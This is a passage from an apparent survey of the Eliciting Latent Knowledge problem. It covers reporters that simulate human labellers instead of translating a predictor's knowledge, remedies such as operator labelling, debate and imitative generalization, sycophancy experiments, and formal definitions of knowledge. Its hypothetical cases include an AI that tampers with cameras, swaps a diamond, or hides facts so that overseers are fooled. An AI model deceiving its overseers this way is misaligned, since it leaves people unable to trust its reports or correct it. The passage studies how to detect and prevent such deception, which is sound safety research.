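A simulator needs a model of the people who label the data, and it may reuse the predictor's. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them has to model much of what people notice, believe and say, so the simulator only has to find the part that predicts the labeller's answer. The direct translator has to learn how the predictor's concepts correspond to human language, which may take much more information (10,000 bits against 1,000, in one of Christiano's made-up examples). Christiano and colleagues think some reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together.

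The reporter could instead build its own model of the labeller. HumanAnswer can work this way, since it needs only the person's P and O and the meanings of words. Building such a model is more complex than reusing an existing one, but it may still be simpler than c if the predictor's concepts are very different from the person's.

Christiano first concentrated on reuse, but the 2021 report treats the separate model as the harder case. Developers might try to stop the reporter from reusing what the predictor knows about people by keeping information about people out of the predictor, though Christiano thought this would be difficult in practice. Even if reuse were prevented, the reporter could learn its own model of the labeller, and might do so because that was simpler than translating honestly.

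A method that prevents this second kind of simulation probably has to rely on something other than simplicity. It would probably prevent reuse as well, because the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects. The separate model also requires fewer assumptions, since it can arise in any domain, even if the predictor has never had to model a person. Christiano and colleagues call the change of focus a small step forward.

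Christiano and colleagues doubt that the predictor's knowledge of people will make an honest reporter easier to find. They expect any saving from shared knowledge to be available to the simulator too, because both reporters contain a full account of how people answer questions.

### Correcting the labels

Christiano and colleagues think label errors are a less fundamental obstacle than the two reporters performing equally well on perfect data, and they suggest several remedies.

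One way to discourage this simulation is to stop rewarding exact imitation. There are usually many acceptable ways to word an answer, so a reporter trained to predict a person's exact words gains from modelling that person's habits. Christiano and colleagues propose generating an alternative answer A′ for each answer A. The reporter receives a loss of 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer therefore receives no loss as long as people never confidently prefer a different one.

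This makes the training much more forgiving, but it can also give the reporter too little to learn from. Suppose the reporter gives a 10% probability that the diamond will stay in the room, and it does stay. Unlikely things do happen, so it is hard to say that this forecast was unambiguously worse than 90%. Christiano and colleagues think a more detailed training set-up can avoid this problem. The predictor sees the whole video and samples one possible state of the world that would explain it, and the reporter answers questions about that state. In that state the diamond is either in the room or not, so a person can more easily judge a plain answer.

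Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be mistaken. The person can then withhold judgment in doubtful cases, so that only confident judgments go into the training set. Many questions can go unlabeled as long as enough confident cases remain. If the training set needs a billion labels, people might have to be wrong less than once in a billion times. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this level of confidence extraordinary, especially with a critic's help.

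There is good reason to expect the critic to find the errors that matter. If a chair is hidden so well that the model does not know about it either, both reporters will miss it, so the mistaken label does not favour the simulator. The label favours the simulator only if the model knows about the chair and can predict that the person will miss it. A model that knows both things has most of what it needs to explain the mistake.

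It still has to be willing to give the explanation, and the person has to be able to follow it. A sufficiently sophisticated critic may also be able to make a person doubt anything. To prevent this manipulation, Christiano and colleagues would rely on other alignment methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The remedy therefore depends on those methods working.

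Developers can also look for the few labels that do the most damage. Labelling a billion examples with extreme care might cost too much, but it may be enough to recheck or discard the labels that push training towards the simulator. To find them, developers would need situations, kept out of the training set, in which the two reporters disagree. They could then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's answers elsewhere, to find the examples that most affect its answers in these situations. A handful of bad labels might stand out, but a mistake that people make all the time would be spread over too many examples for any of them to stand out.

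Training the honest reporter with fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough, developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But some ways of learning from less data could favour the simulator, particularly if they let the reporter share more of the predictor's machinery. The honest reporter may also need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated.

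Even if all these remedies worked, they would only make the two reporters fit the training data equally well again. Discarding outliers, for instance, works best if training without them would produce the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues therefore look first for a training method that favours the translator on perfect data. They expect any such method to tolerate some errors, but until someone finds one, they see no way to tell how accurate the labels have to be.

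## A better-informed human as the standard

Correcting the labels removes a labeller's mistakes but does not add to what the labeller knows. Developers could instead train the reporter on answers from someone who understands the situation better. This suggests another definition, in which a truthful answer is the one a sufficiently informed person would give. The definition does not mention the predictor's internal state, so at first it seems to need no correspondence map, but it must specify how well informed the person has to be.

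Christiano and colleagues start with a person who knows more than the camera shows, and give that person more knowledge each time the breaker finds a counterexample. They present the resulting strategies as ways to build a training set, but each one also sets a standard for truthful answers.

### The person who made the plan

In the baseline strategy, the labeller only watches the vault. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the actuators, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video. Someone who has just chosen actions to tamper with the camera knows about the tampering, even if the footage looks normal.

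Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software if they searched long enough. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the trick. This fixes the problem with the baseline, where a simulated observer fitted every label.

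However, the observer would understand the plan if the operator explained it, because both have the same Bayes net. A reporter can therefore match the operator by doing the best inference it can in that net, in effect checking for all 100 weaknesses. It will miss some tampering in training, but only where the predictor misses it too, and the direct translator also fails in those cases, so no label favours the translator any more. HumanAnswer is an idealized version of this reporter, so operator labels do not penalize it, although they do penalize copying a hasty observer.

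The reporters give different answers once an AI makes the plans. The vault's AI might, for example, corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The human's Bayes net does not contain this fact, so even the best inference in it would not reveal the tampering. It is also unclear what the operator would say, because no human chose the plan. A reporter that predicts operators' labels might model an operator who chose the actions by luck and is as surprised as the observers. Christiano and colleagues add that the most likely explanation could be worse, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

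Developers can also pool what different people know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes doing this for multiple-choice questions that are too hard for any one specialist. A specialist may still rule out one option without knowing which is right. Suppose there are K options, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. A model with accuracy A then picks the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1). If there are four options and this happens 5% of the time, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 5% = 85%. Developers can therefore estimate accuracy without knowing the right answer to any question. But the method cannot detect an error that no specialist would recognize. Christiano and colleagues already let "the human Bayes net" stand for a combination of many people's knowledge, so pooling does not help with the transistor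 attack.

### More evidence for the labeller

Another option is to show the labeller extra evidence, such as readings from a second set of cameras, which the predictor was not trained to forecast. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano worries that training would produce a better human simulator. The simulator would predict the readings of all the sensors and report what a person would infer from them. Predicting the full set may not be much harder than predicting one set, especially if the AI can notice the extra sensors or guess from the developers' habits where they are.

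No sensor would help against some kinds of tampering. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that takes apart the objects in a room and replaces them with fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk.

An AI could also suggest experiments to expose tampering, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty. But it might suggest experiments that create convincing signs of tampering where there was none. Developers could guard against this by suspecting a room only if a short experiment makes it look wrong. Christiano replies that heavier tampering may take longer to expose. Suppose it takes N steps to expose 10N + 100 steps of tampering. Tampering that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose. In 300 steps, the AI could also fake signs of tampering in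 an untouched room, so the most heavily altered room would look no more suspicious than an untouched one.

### Helping people understand more

The transistor attack succeeds because the person's world model lacks something, so the next step is to improve that world model. Christiano and colleagues call everything people do to improve it "doing science", from reading books to running experiments, and suppose that AI assistants speed it up. Developers might train the assistants through debate or iterated amplification. In amplification, the assistants learn only tasks that people can split repeatedly into smaller tasks until a person can check each piece. Both methods have many unsolved problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the methods work and that the assistants are honest.

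This fixes the problem with operator labelling. An operator who has learned the fact about transistors can use it to fool the camera and then label the result correctly. A reporter that relies on the original human net gets that label wrong.

The new counterexample concerns the resources needed for training. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to improve its predictions, whereas scientists make changes that they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to need the same effort to learn the same things. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more resources to train.

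Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor. Within that limit, people and their assistants may never learn some of what the predictor knows. A reporter could then do its best inference in the most advanced net people can reach, and pass every check they can make. It would still fail to report an attack that depends on knowledge outside that net.

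*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a 2022 reply, points out that this objection is about the cost of debate and amplification, not their reliability. Someone who just wants to keep a diamond safe isn't competing with anyone, and would do well to pay five times as much for a vault based on debate. The owner could also use debate to choose the vault's actions in the first place. This is a fair point about the vault, but Christiano and colleagues are more concerned about a world in which AI systems with incomprehensible plans are so useful that someone will build them if the safe alternative is too expensive.

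Time and effort matter even less for a definition, which can appeal to a judgment that would take people a thousand years to reach. But the definition then assumes that people would eventually reach it. Christiano and colleagues say that a builder could defeat their counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they do not know how a builder would show this.

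Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging Opus 4.6, and so was Gemini 3 Flash when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results suggest that a judge needs a fair amount of understanding before debate can add to it, though they may not carry over to people because the judges were AI models.

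### Adopting the most predictive model

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does, people could try to use a similar search to improve their own world model, which is the idea behind imitative generalization. *Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts Christiano's original argument that neural networks generalize badly because they start from the wrong prior (how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing any data).

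Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the method with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new ones some are on grass. Two rules fit the labels equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. A network might learn either rule, but a person would find the first much more plausible. The method makes use of this preference:

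1. Developers let z stand for a set of written instructions for labelling photographs. They train one model to predict how plausible people find any given z, and another to predict how likely people think a label is if they assume that z is right.
2. They search for the z with the highest score, log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and the probabilities are those a person would assign.
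3. They give the best instructions to people, who use them to label new photographs, and train a model to imitate the results.

Both rules for huskies fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on the person's prior. The final labels approximate what a person would say after learning from the whole dataset.

To apply this to the vault, Christiano and colleagues let z be a change to the human's Bayes net, and search for the change that lets AI-assisted people predict the videos best. A person then uses the revised net to operate the vault and label what happened. Searching directly for whatever predicts well is meant to spare people the work of discovering it through science. If the search works, it finds the best net that the available compute allows.

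People also have to be able to use what the search finds. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows would be impossibly long, so Barnes suggests that z could be a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A note could wrongly label the snow detector as a husky detector and still fit the original photographs equally well. But people could reject that note as implausible if they saw that snow could set off the detector without any contribution from ears, tail or fur.

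This check works only if people recognize the parts of the net. In the worst case, an ontology mismatch, the most predictive net has no node for "diamond" or "robber". The search might also keep those nodes but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net could forecast the footage very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room. The definition therefore still needs the correspondence map, especially when the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar.

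Christiano and colleagues do not consider this hopeless. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code and a program that turns it into video. Civilization might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but people who can watch themselves walking around in the video might find the matching parts of the code in a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize it in any net they might be given, but they cannot yet do so. Without such a description, a search for a reporter that satisfies people could produce another human simulator, one that reasons in the best net people can understand.

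### Describing an ideal evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which Harris, Corra and colleagues published in August 2026, proposes an approach that requires fewer resources. Developers attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the model learns how the rewarded answers depend on who is judging. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any described in training, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the answers that evaluator would reward.

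In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on slanted political writing, with labels describing four editorial perspectives from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The training set came from 3,240 pairs of prompts with opposing stances. The researchers then tested the model with a new label, "UNBIASED", on 1,350 new pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the trained model treated both sides alike.

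In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. About half the answers were wrong. The label for the evaluator's suggestibility ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in testing.

Each experiment had two controls, one trained without labels and one trained with randomly shuffled labels. The averages below cover five training runs for the political task and nine for the arithmetic task.

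| Model | Even-handed on politics | Refusals on politics | False approvals in arithmetic | Accuracy in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels clearly helped, but in politics they recovered less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. Arithmetic accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

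The arithmetic task has definite right answers, so it better tests whether extrapolation can reach the truth. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for pointing this out and s for agreeing, where s ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in proportion to the label. Training therefore already rewarded correcting the user more than agreeing for every label below about 67%. A model that had learned to correct the user at 40% only had to do the same at 0%. The model trained without labels had no such guidance, because agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it. The researchers also chose which saved version of the model to keep by testing it with a label of about 17%, outside the training range, so the strict labels had already influenced the choice.

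These results show that a model can use a label to determine when to give a true answer that was rewarded in training, but ELK requires the model to report something that no evaluator in training could have checked. A closer test would use evaluators who all miss the same errors, and see whether describing an ideal evaluator gets the model to report those errors. The political experiment does not test this, because it measures success by a judge model's rating of balance. The judge also belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, and the researchers say it may have favoured that family's style.

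The description of the ideal evaluator also matters. An evaluator with 0% suggestibility does not reward flattery but may still know nothing about transistors. If the model simulates an expert watching good cameras, it will give that expert's opinion. It would have to translate its own knowledge into human terms only if it simulated someone who knew everything it knew but still thought in human concepts, and its answers would then match the direct translator's.

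Harris and colleagues recognize that a model might not believe such a description. It could use the labels only as clues to which of the real evaluators is judging, and ignore a standard that none of them could meet. They expect the model to believe the labels to some extent, because in training the labels help it predict how it will be judged, but they remain uncertain. They also accept that developers may describe their evaluators wrongly. They reply that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving perfect feedback, and that the method can be useful without solving the whole problem.

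### Where human judgment reaches far enough

The case for this standard is strongest when people can learn everything relevant that the predictor knows. For example, if an AI critic points out a subtle bug, a programmer can often confirm it by running the code. The informed person and the direct translator then agree, and people can identify the truthful answer without interpreting the predictor's internal state.

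Some of the optimists Christiano and colleagues describe think such cases may be enough. They hope to use only AI systems whose work people can break into understandable parts, and to have those systems help solve alignment before stronger ones arrive. Christiano and colleagues would also rely on informed judgment if they had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice. They would push debate and amplification as far as possible, give the reporters deliberately tricky cases, and keep some of the reporters' training data from the predictor so that it could not reliably infer what the evaluators could detect. They think this may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

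People could also extend their judgment over time. In one scheme, a person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and chooses which one to trust with later decisions. For example, they might choose a version who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last one judges what the AI should do now. Small errors could add up, but Christiano and colleagues note that people already take this risk whenever their choices affect who they will be tomorrow.

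At every step, though, the person relies on the AI to answer plain questions, such as whether the healthy-looking human on camera is real. The scheme might help people decide what they ultimately want, but it cannot define a truthful reporter because it needs one from the start.

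## Knowledge defined by its role in prediction

The previous definitions compare a reporter's answers with what informed people would say, or with a translation into human concepts. Another approach defines the predictor's knowledge by what its forecasts depend on. On this view, a predictor knows that a camera is faulty if its forecasts succeed because something inside it tracks the fault. A truthful reporter must never contradict what the predictor knows in this sense.

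Christiano and colleagues include a similar idea in their statement of the ELK problem. The trained model must not give an answer A if it unambiguously "knows" that another answer, A′, is better. An appendix to the 2021 report gives their informal criteria for "knows", listing seven features that together make a convincing case that a model knows something.

### The 2021 criteria

Four of the features cover conditions that any counterexample has to meet. The model must understand the question, and its answer must be unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues also require the fact in question, which they call Z, to have observable effects that people roughly understand.

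The other three features connect Z to the predictor's loss, the penalty it receives for bad forecasts:

- **Relevance:** the best forecast depends on Z, so different forecasts would have scored well if Z had been different.
- **A working feature:** some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with Z, and this correlation causes the model to get a lower loss.
- **Success in this case:** the model's output scores much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have if A had been the better answer. The same feature is responsible for the difference.

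Suppose a plan plays old footage through the camera feed while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor forecasts an undisturbed diamond on screen. A live feed would show the thief, so the best forecast depends on whether someone has replaced the feed. Some internal feature is active whenever the footage is old, and without it the predictor would wrongly forecast a thief. A reporter that says the feed is live therefore contradicts something the predictor knows.

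Christiano and colleagues offer the list as strong evidence of knowledge, not as a definition. They do not consider the features necessary, and they cannot say how to test for them in an arbitrary model. They also accept that all seven features might be present in a case where the model intuitively did not know the better answer. In a later exchange with Demski, Christiano gave a shorter version, in which a model knows the value of X only if it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. Christiano added that this is still not well defined, and that this is the main reason ELK itself is not well defined.

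The criteria also apply only when A′ is right. Suppose the predictor assigns a 90% probability to a theft that never happened, and the reporter says the diamond is safe. The answer is true, so the criteria do not rule it out, but it misrepresents the predictor's estimate. A definition based on the agent's beliefs, like that of Friedl and colleagues, can cover this case.

### Choosing the alternative

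The last criterion compares the real world with one in which A would have been the better answer, but there are usually many such worlds. Suppose the vault drops the diamond through a trapdoor and raises a glass copy in its place, and the reporter says that the original is still there. To test whether the predictor knew a better answer, we have to imagine a world in which it is.

If the vault had never started the mechanism, the footage would have looked the same and the forecast would have been just as accurate, so the predictor seems not to have known about the swap. If the trapdoor had instead jammed halfway, the camera would have shown the diamond lurching, and the forecast would have been wrong. Christiano and colleagues treat a swapped diamond as a standard case of hidden knowledge, so they need a comparison like the second, but their list gives no rule for choosing it.

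Demski discusses a related difficulty in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), starting from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick holds that someone knows a true proposition if they believe it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row and correctly expects the last one to fall. If we imagine that the last domino stays up because someone reaches in to hold it, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it saw only the push. If we apply Nozick's account this way, the predictor does not know that the last domino will fall, which seems wrong.

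Demski therefore replaces the imagined intervention with conditional probabilities. When the last domino stays up, usually nobody pushed the first, and the predictor would have seen that. This definition depends on a high correlation between X and the reporter saying X. Demski warns that a correlation found in training may not last once the system is in use.

The 2021 criterion instead keeps the forecast fixed and changes the world. If the last domino had stayed up, the forecast would have been wrong, so the predictor passes. This test alone would be too easy, because a model that predicts every domino will fall also passes whenever one does. The requirement for a working feature excludes that model, because nothing inside it varies with whether the domino falls.

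### L-knowledge

In March 2022 Demski proposed a definition of knowledge based on how easily a program could extract the information. For example, if you own a book describing a faster way to sort data, you know the method in a practical sense because you can look it up when you need it, but you don't know it if you own only an encrypted copy.

To define L-knowledge of a variable X, which is either true or false, Demski imagines a program that reads the predictor's execution trace, the full record of its computation in a given situation. The program outputs two bits. The first indicates whether the program can determine X in this situation. If it can, the second gives the value of X, and it must be right in every situation where the program claims to be able to tell. If the program has length K and takes time T to run, the predictor has L-knowledge of X in that situation when the first bit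 is "yes" and

K + log T < L

The program has to work across situations because otherwise the definition would be trivial. One very short program always outputs "true" and another always outputs "false", so one of them is right in any single case. A program can still meet the definition trivially by recognizing one situation, giving a memorized answer, and abstaining everywhere else. Demski thinks such overcounting is acceptable for safety, because a reporter that reveals more than the predictor knows does no harm. Undercounting is more worrying, because the definition excludes a program that is right 95% of the time, so Demski considers allowing some errors.

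The encrypted book shows how hard it is to choose L. Suppose its key has 256 bits. A short program could try every key until it found readable text, which would take up to about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. No computer could finish this search, but running time enters the total as a base-2 logarithm, so the search adds only about 256, plus a little for the time each attempt takes. A program that translates unfamiliar concepts might be 10,000 bits long, so any L high enough to allow that translation would also make the encrypted book count as known.

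The use-based definition avoids this problem because the predictor's forecasts do not depend on what the encrypted book contains. It may also limit the cost of translation. Demski had worried that ELK would be intractable if the correct translation could be arbitrarily complex. Christiano replied that a reporter can grow without limit and still be small compared with its predictor, for instance if it always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. If knowledge is what the predictor actually uses, Christiano saw some hope of a bound:

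complexity of the reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + a term that depends only on the human's model

This is plausible because the predictor has already done the computation that makes its forecasts depend on the fact, but it is unproven. A predictor might depend on a fact through thousands of small shortcuts without ever calculating the fact itself, and combining them into an answer could take a lot of computation. Demski notes that a reporter that needs little computation may also be hard to find.

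Demski sketches a stricter notion that might make the search easier, in which the predictor must also know what it knows. Someone might believe that water consists of tiny demons but make the same predictions as a chemist. A slightly different version of this person would give the chemist's answers, but the person does not know that. To deceive people deliberately, an AI must know that it could tell them the truth, so a reporter limited to this kind of knowledge might still expose deception. Demski did not have a formal definition of this stricter notion.

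### Facts the forecasts do not need

A predictor may represent a fact that makes no difference to its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts the next hour of footage by simulating the whole building, including a slow gas leak that won't affect anything on camera for a week. Under the use-based definition, the predictor does not know about the leak, so a reporter could deny the leak and still count as truthful, even though the building's owner would certainly want to be told about it.

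Demski separates two dangers. An AI might use hidden information against people, for example by launching itself into space with the diamond while the sensors show nothing unusual. Or it might neglect the information, for example by doing nothing when it understands that a burglar is taking the diamond with an undetectable trick, because its reward is unaffected. The use-based definition handles the launch well, since the AI's plan depends on the hidden information. It can miss the burglary if nothing the AI does depends on the trick. L-knowledge can cover both, because it requires only that a program using few resources could extract the information. Demski conjectures that an AI always has L-knowledge, for some fairly low L, of anything its plans importantly rely on.

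This limitation is less serious for the narrow questions in ELK than the gas leak example suggests. Those questions are mostly about why the footage looks normal, and a predictor usually has to take the cause into account to forecast the footage correctly. The limitation matters more if people want the reporter to warn them about anything dangerous that the predictor happens to represent.

### Tracking the diamond or the belief

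A feature can correlate with a fact because it tracks what people believe. Suppose the predictor forecasts both the footage and a guard's written log, and the guard is right about the diamond in 990 of 1,000 training cases. A feature that always matches the guard's belief also matches the diamond's presence in those 990 cases, and it lowers the loss because it helps forecast the log.

The criteria give the right result here, because the feature lowers the loss through its correlation with the guard's belief, and its match with the diamond is a side effect. In the ten cases where the guard is wrong, the feature matches the guard's belief, so it cannot explain any success in predicting what happens to the diamond. The predictor may still know about the diamond through some other feature.

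If the guard is right in all 1,000 cases, the training losses can't distinguish the two explanations. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk of finding a neuron that stands for "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest ruling this out by checking how it relates to other neurons. For example, a neuron for the diamond should influence forecasts of reflections in the glass even when nobody is looking. They doubt that such checks will be enough when human concepts are complicated functions of the model's internals, because a reporter could then invent the structure researchers hope to find. Probes trained on language models have the same ambiguity.

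Even when the two features are clearly distinct, the use-based definition does not determine which fact answers the question "Is the diamond there?", because the predictor knows both. Matching the question to the right fact still requires a correspondence map, though the definition narrows the map's task to information the predictor uses.

### Models inside the predictor

A predictor may also train models of its own. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that identifies the objects in a scene and then trains a small model to simulate how they interact. This inner model may have latent knowledge. For instance, if it infers that one object is hollow and this improves the forecast, the use-based definition should count that fact as known.

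The requirement that a feature reliably correlate with the fact is hard to apply here, because the predictor builds a new inner model for each scene and the information may be in a different place each time. The feature would have to be something like "whatever represents hollowness in the model built for this scene".

A fixed translation fails for the same reason, so for each input the reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem by training an inner reporter for the inner model. Christiano and colleagues worry that training would instead produce a "meta-human-simulator", which trains its inner reporter to answer as a person would.

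Christiano and colleagues sketch several responses. Developers could make the inner model visible to people during training, so that they can apply ELK to it themselves. Developers could also require each answer to come with evidence that it is a good one, such as evidence that it came from the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well. Some solutions to ELK might also carry over to inner models unchanged, though Christiano and colleagues have not found one that clearly does.

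The predictor might also use an inner model to plan its calculations, as a person plans work on scratch paper. Those calculations could build up knowledge that the inner model lacks, so the reporter would have at least two places to search. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether inner models account for most of the difficulty of ELK or become easy to handle once the basic problem is solved. They expect their best practical methods to fail for large enough models of this kind.

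### Truth beyond observations

The use-based definition measures knowledge by success in forecasting observations, but Z is a fact about the world behind those observations. Demski explains why a definition cannot rely on observations alone. If a learner's only task is to forecast what it will observe, the obvious meaning of "true" is "predicts correctly". Demski accepts this as a way to learn but calls it "solipsistic" as a theory of truth, because it gives no meaning to statements about other people or external objects. In the vault example, it would not distinguish a real diamond from a fake that no sensor could ever detect.

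Demski calls this a first-person perspective and compares it to the words "left" and "right", which depend on who is speaking. "West" and "east" belong to a third-person perspective, which people facing different ways can share. The reporter has to translate the predictor's first-person beliefs into the third-person language people use.

Demski formalizes this by imagining a probability distribution P over both events in the world and the predictor's entire computation. The reporter answers a question about X with P(X | e), the probability of X given the computation's execution trace e. A pattern of activity in the predictor therefore means whatever it is evidence for. In one version, P is the distribution a person would reach by reasoning perfectly from their own model of the world. This reporter resembles the human simulator, but it uses the predictor's internal state as well as the footage.

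Demski admits that this is a bit absurd, because it amounts to asking idealized people to study the predictor and work out what they can. The argument for it is that if people could ever come to trust some other reporter, even after unlimited thinking, they would already have taken that reporter's advice into account.

Demski recognizes two serious objections. First, the distribution must already cover the unfamiliar ways in which the predictor might represent the world, and assign probabilities to ordinary events in each, so much of the translation problem has to be solved in advance. Second, the reporter would report conclusions the predictor never reached. If the trace shows that the predictor has seen how the dominoes are arranged, a perfect reasoner would work out how they fall, even if the predictor never did.

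### Statements as variables

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability of statements directly. Its world model generates theories to explain the data and weights each one by how simple it is and how likely the data would be if the theory were true. A second component answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions using these weights. The exact calculation would be intractable, so a neural network approximates it.

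The design treats the truth of a statement as a hidden cause of people saying it. Lies and mistakes are other possible causes. The system observes that someone made the statement and has to infer whether it is true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal account. Each valid statement has a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. Before training, a processing step marks every record as either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act. For example, the dataset records only that the Flat Earth Society claims the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and leaves the claim itself as a hypothesis.

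The training target is the posterior probability, meaning the probability after taking the data into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a dataset of n records, y is the statement in question, and x is any further condition. People can ask for the probability of y or, as a separate query, the probability that someone asserts y. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

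A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record, so that the system doesn't merely imitate what people say. If the record shows that someone asserted x, one of these statements must be "x is true". The predictor gives this statement a probability, and training adjusts the predictor according to how well such explanations account for the data. The design therefore includes the use-based idea, because each claim's truth has to help explain the records.

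### A claim that most texts repeat

Suppose 80 of 100 texts assert p and the other 20 deny it. A model that imitates these texts will assert p about 80% of the time. An invented calculation shows how a system that estimates the truth of p could reach 10% from the same texts plus one measurement:

1. Before any evidence, p is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1.
2. Nearly all the texts copy one popular source. The source is twice as likely to assert p if p is true, so the texts together raise the odds to 2 to 1.
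3. A direct measurement gives a result that is 18 times as likely if p is false. The odds fall to 2 to 18, or 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%.

The system can still assign an 80% probability that the next text will assert p, because that text's author will probably copy the same source. This does not conflict with the probability it assigns to p being true, since a text can assert p even if p is false.

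The 10% figure depends heavily on the system recognizing that the texts copy each other. If it instead treated them as 100 independent opinions, each with a 60% chance of being right, each assertion would multiply the odds of p by 1.5 and each denial would divide them by 1.5. Together, the texts would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶⁰, or about 37 billion. The measurement would hardly matter, and the system would become almost certain of p. A separate variable for truth lets the system disagree with the majority, but the system also needs a good theory of why people say what they say.

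Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to avoid confidence that the posterior, Pₙ, does not support. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when Pₙ assigns it less than 90%. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the predictor converges to Pₙ on nearly all the questions people ask. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the hard part is building a system that satisfies it.

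### What ties a statement to its meaning

The calculation also assumes that the variable labelled "p" stands for p, which the label doesn't guarantee. For example, the variable named "the diamond is in the vault" might track whether the guard would say the diamond is there. The system would then be a human simulator despite the label.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the evidence will tie each variable to its ordinary meaning, because the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, logical consequences and the claims of many different authors. If "the diamond is in the vault" really meant "the guard believes it is", it would fail to predict the reading of a scale under the pedestal whenever the guard was wrong. The system would need extra rules for these cases, and the prior favours simpler theories.

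They also expect facts to be better than other claims at explaining what people say. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain statements in textbooks, laboratory notes and news reports, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Facts also constrain one another. Two people can make contradictory claims, but the claims cannot both be true.

This argument is convincing when people make varied mistakes and some measurements reveal them, but much weaker when everyone makes the same mistake and no measurement in the data exposes it. In that case, "what people believe" explains the records at least as well as "what is true", and may be simpler. An undetected hack of every sensor would be an example, and ELK is most needed in cases like this.

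Bengio and colleagues present these claims about meaning as assumptions to test in any real system. A tester could compare the system's answers to "X" and "someone said X", check that paraphrases and translations get the same probability, and look for contradictions. These tests would be especially useful on subjects where the training data contain many claims but few direct measurements. If the meaning of a statement remains unclear, the system should spread its probability over the possible readings rather than commit to a wrong one.

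Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that sorts facts from claims but do not provide an algorithm for it, and they acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK. The statements and their probabilities cover only what the system can put into words, and the neural network that produces them may contain other information in its hidden layers. Because that network is itself a predictor, a hidden feature could lower its loss by tracking a fact that none of its statements express. Under the use-based definition, the network would know that fact.

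## Selecting a reporter by complexity, speed and dependence

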